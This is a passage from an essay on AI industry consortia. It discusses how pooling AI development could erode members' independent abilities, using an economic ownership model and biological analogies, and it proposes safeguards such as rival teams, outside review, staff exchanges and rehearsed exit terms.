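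A company may also choose to give up an ability, even if it can predict the consequences perfectly, because most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose its own testing team costs $20 million a year, and the company would lose $500 million if the consortium failed and it had no such team. If the consortium has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, the team saves the company an average of only $10 million a year, so closing the team makes financial sense. But if not having the team during a failure would also cost the public $2 billion, the team's average benefit to everyone is $50 million a year, far more than it costs.

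Another objection is that knowledge moves between organisations through published papers and people who change jobs. This is a good reason to worry less about a loose consortium whose members still hire from each other, but a weaker one for a national project that restricts publication and stops its staff from working elsewhere.

Developers can also store their code and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and copy both exactly. A developer with good backups would keep far more than the weapons complex did with Fogbank. It would still need suitable chips and people who understood why the system worked as it did. Its stored models could also soon fall behind competitors' models. But AI may reduce the need for experienced people. If models can do much of the research, they could help a small team rebuild what it had lost.

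AI could preserve tacit knowledge too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can learn skills from records of how experts work, including transcripts and eye movements. Knowledge that once existed only in people's heads would then be easy to store and copy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out who should own a business's assets when this happens. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with a physical asset, such as a café, and some local knowledge. While that knowledge cannot leave the managers' heads, the business does best if they own the assets, because ownership gives them more reason to invest effort. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge, central ownership is better if

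λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ measures how much more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both assets together. α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.5, central ownership is better when λ is above 2.5. If α is 0.2, λ only has to be above 1.6. (Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, since the formula gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one.)

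AI also makes central control more attractive by letting headquarters process more information. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their assets, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With five managers and α = 0.2, the threshold is 3.25 if headquarters can handle two assets, but 1.3 if it can handle all five.

The model is about businesses in general, but it suggests how a consortium could gain more control over AI developers. In a consortium, α would measure how much a member could achieve alone. If λ is 2 and α is 0.5, the formula does not favour central ownership. But if the members come to rely on shared services and α falls to 0.2, the formula does favour it, even though coordination is no more valuable than before. Similarly, an endosymbiont's gene losses can make its host take over more of its work, which allows further losses.

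So recording tacit knowledge could preserve the consortium's abilities without keeping its members independent. If the consortium owned the records, a member that left might be unable to take them. Mitochondria are in a similar position, because most of the genes they need are in the cell's nucleus, which they do not control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry that people with less bargaining power will invest less in their own skills. In an early example of central control, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it, which would give them little practice at planning.

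AI can't record or centralise everything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI has more trouble with rare situations, for which there is little data, although they expect this weakness to shrink. Local decisions may also work better when conditions change quickly. AI safety often involves both rare dangers and rapid change, so experienced people may remain useful there for longer than in routine work.

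### Safeguards and their costs

Disuse, weak review and dependence on a single body are the causes most likely to matter for a merged project. Rival teams would help with disuse, because more than one group would keep doing the same work. They would also give the project an alternative if its main approach failed.

The teams would have to use different methods. Corrigan warns that the US AI industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots. The industry already shows some signs of this, since the largest companies have spent years building ever larger language models. Merely keeping several companies in business would not solve the problem.

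Rival teams need their own staff and computing power, so the project would give up some of the savings that make pooling attractive. They might also race each other and neglect safety. The project could limit this by setting a common pace and rewarding teams for finding each other's mistakes. Corrigan notes that too much or too little competition can reduce innovation, so adding rivals will not always help.

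Outside review would make faults harder to miss, especially if the reviewers used different methods from the project's own staff. The project should not be able to veto their conclusions, though it may have good reasons to redact technical secrets. Reviewers would need time and access, which could delay releases and increase the risk of leaks. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and if every project hired the same ones, their reviews would add less variety.

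Members also need practice at working alone. A developer's contractual right to run its own safety tests is worth little if its staff no longer know how to run them. Once a year, each member could test a model without the consortium's staff or software, then compare the results with the consortium's. It could also train a small model on another supplier's chips. A two-week exercise would use about 4 percent of the participants' working year, as well as computing power. The exercise could still give false confidence, because training a frontier model brings problems that training a small one does not reveal.

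Exchanging staff would help members of an AI consortium keep their tacit knowledge. Sematech's members lent it engineers for up to two and a half years, and a similar arrangement could ensure that people who learned new skills in the consortium eventually brought them back to their employers. The main risk is to security, since everyone who moves takes secrets with them. Frequent exchanges could also make all the teams think alike, and further swaps would then bring in little that was new, just as recombination between near-identical bacteria adds little genetic variation. It might be best to keep some review teams out of the exchange.

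The last safeguard is exit terms that members have tested. These terms should specify whether a departing developer can take copies of its code, data and model weights, which staff can return to it, and how long it can keep using the consortium's chips. Members could rehearse a separation by moving one important system to another supplier and running it there for a month. Such rehearsals cost money, and keeping spare chips available for a departure would cost much more.

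Letting members leave easily also weakens the consortium. A member could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a safety rule, and one departure could restart a race among the rest. The law could reduce this danger by applying the same safety rules to every developer, whether or not it belongs to the consortium. A company could then still leave to escape bad management, but it would gain much less by leaving to avoid safety testing.
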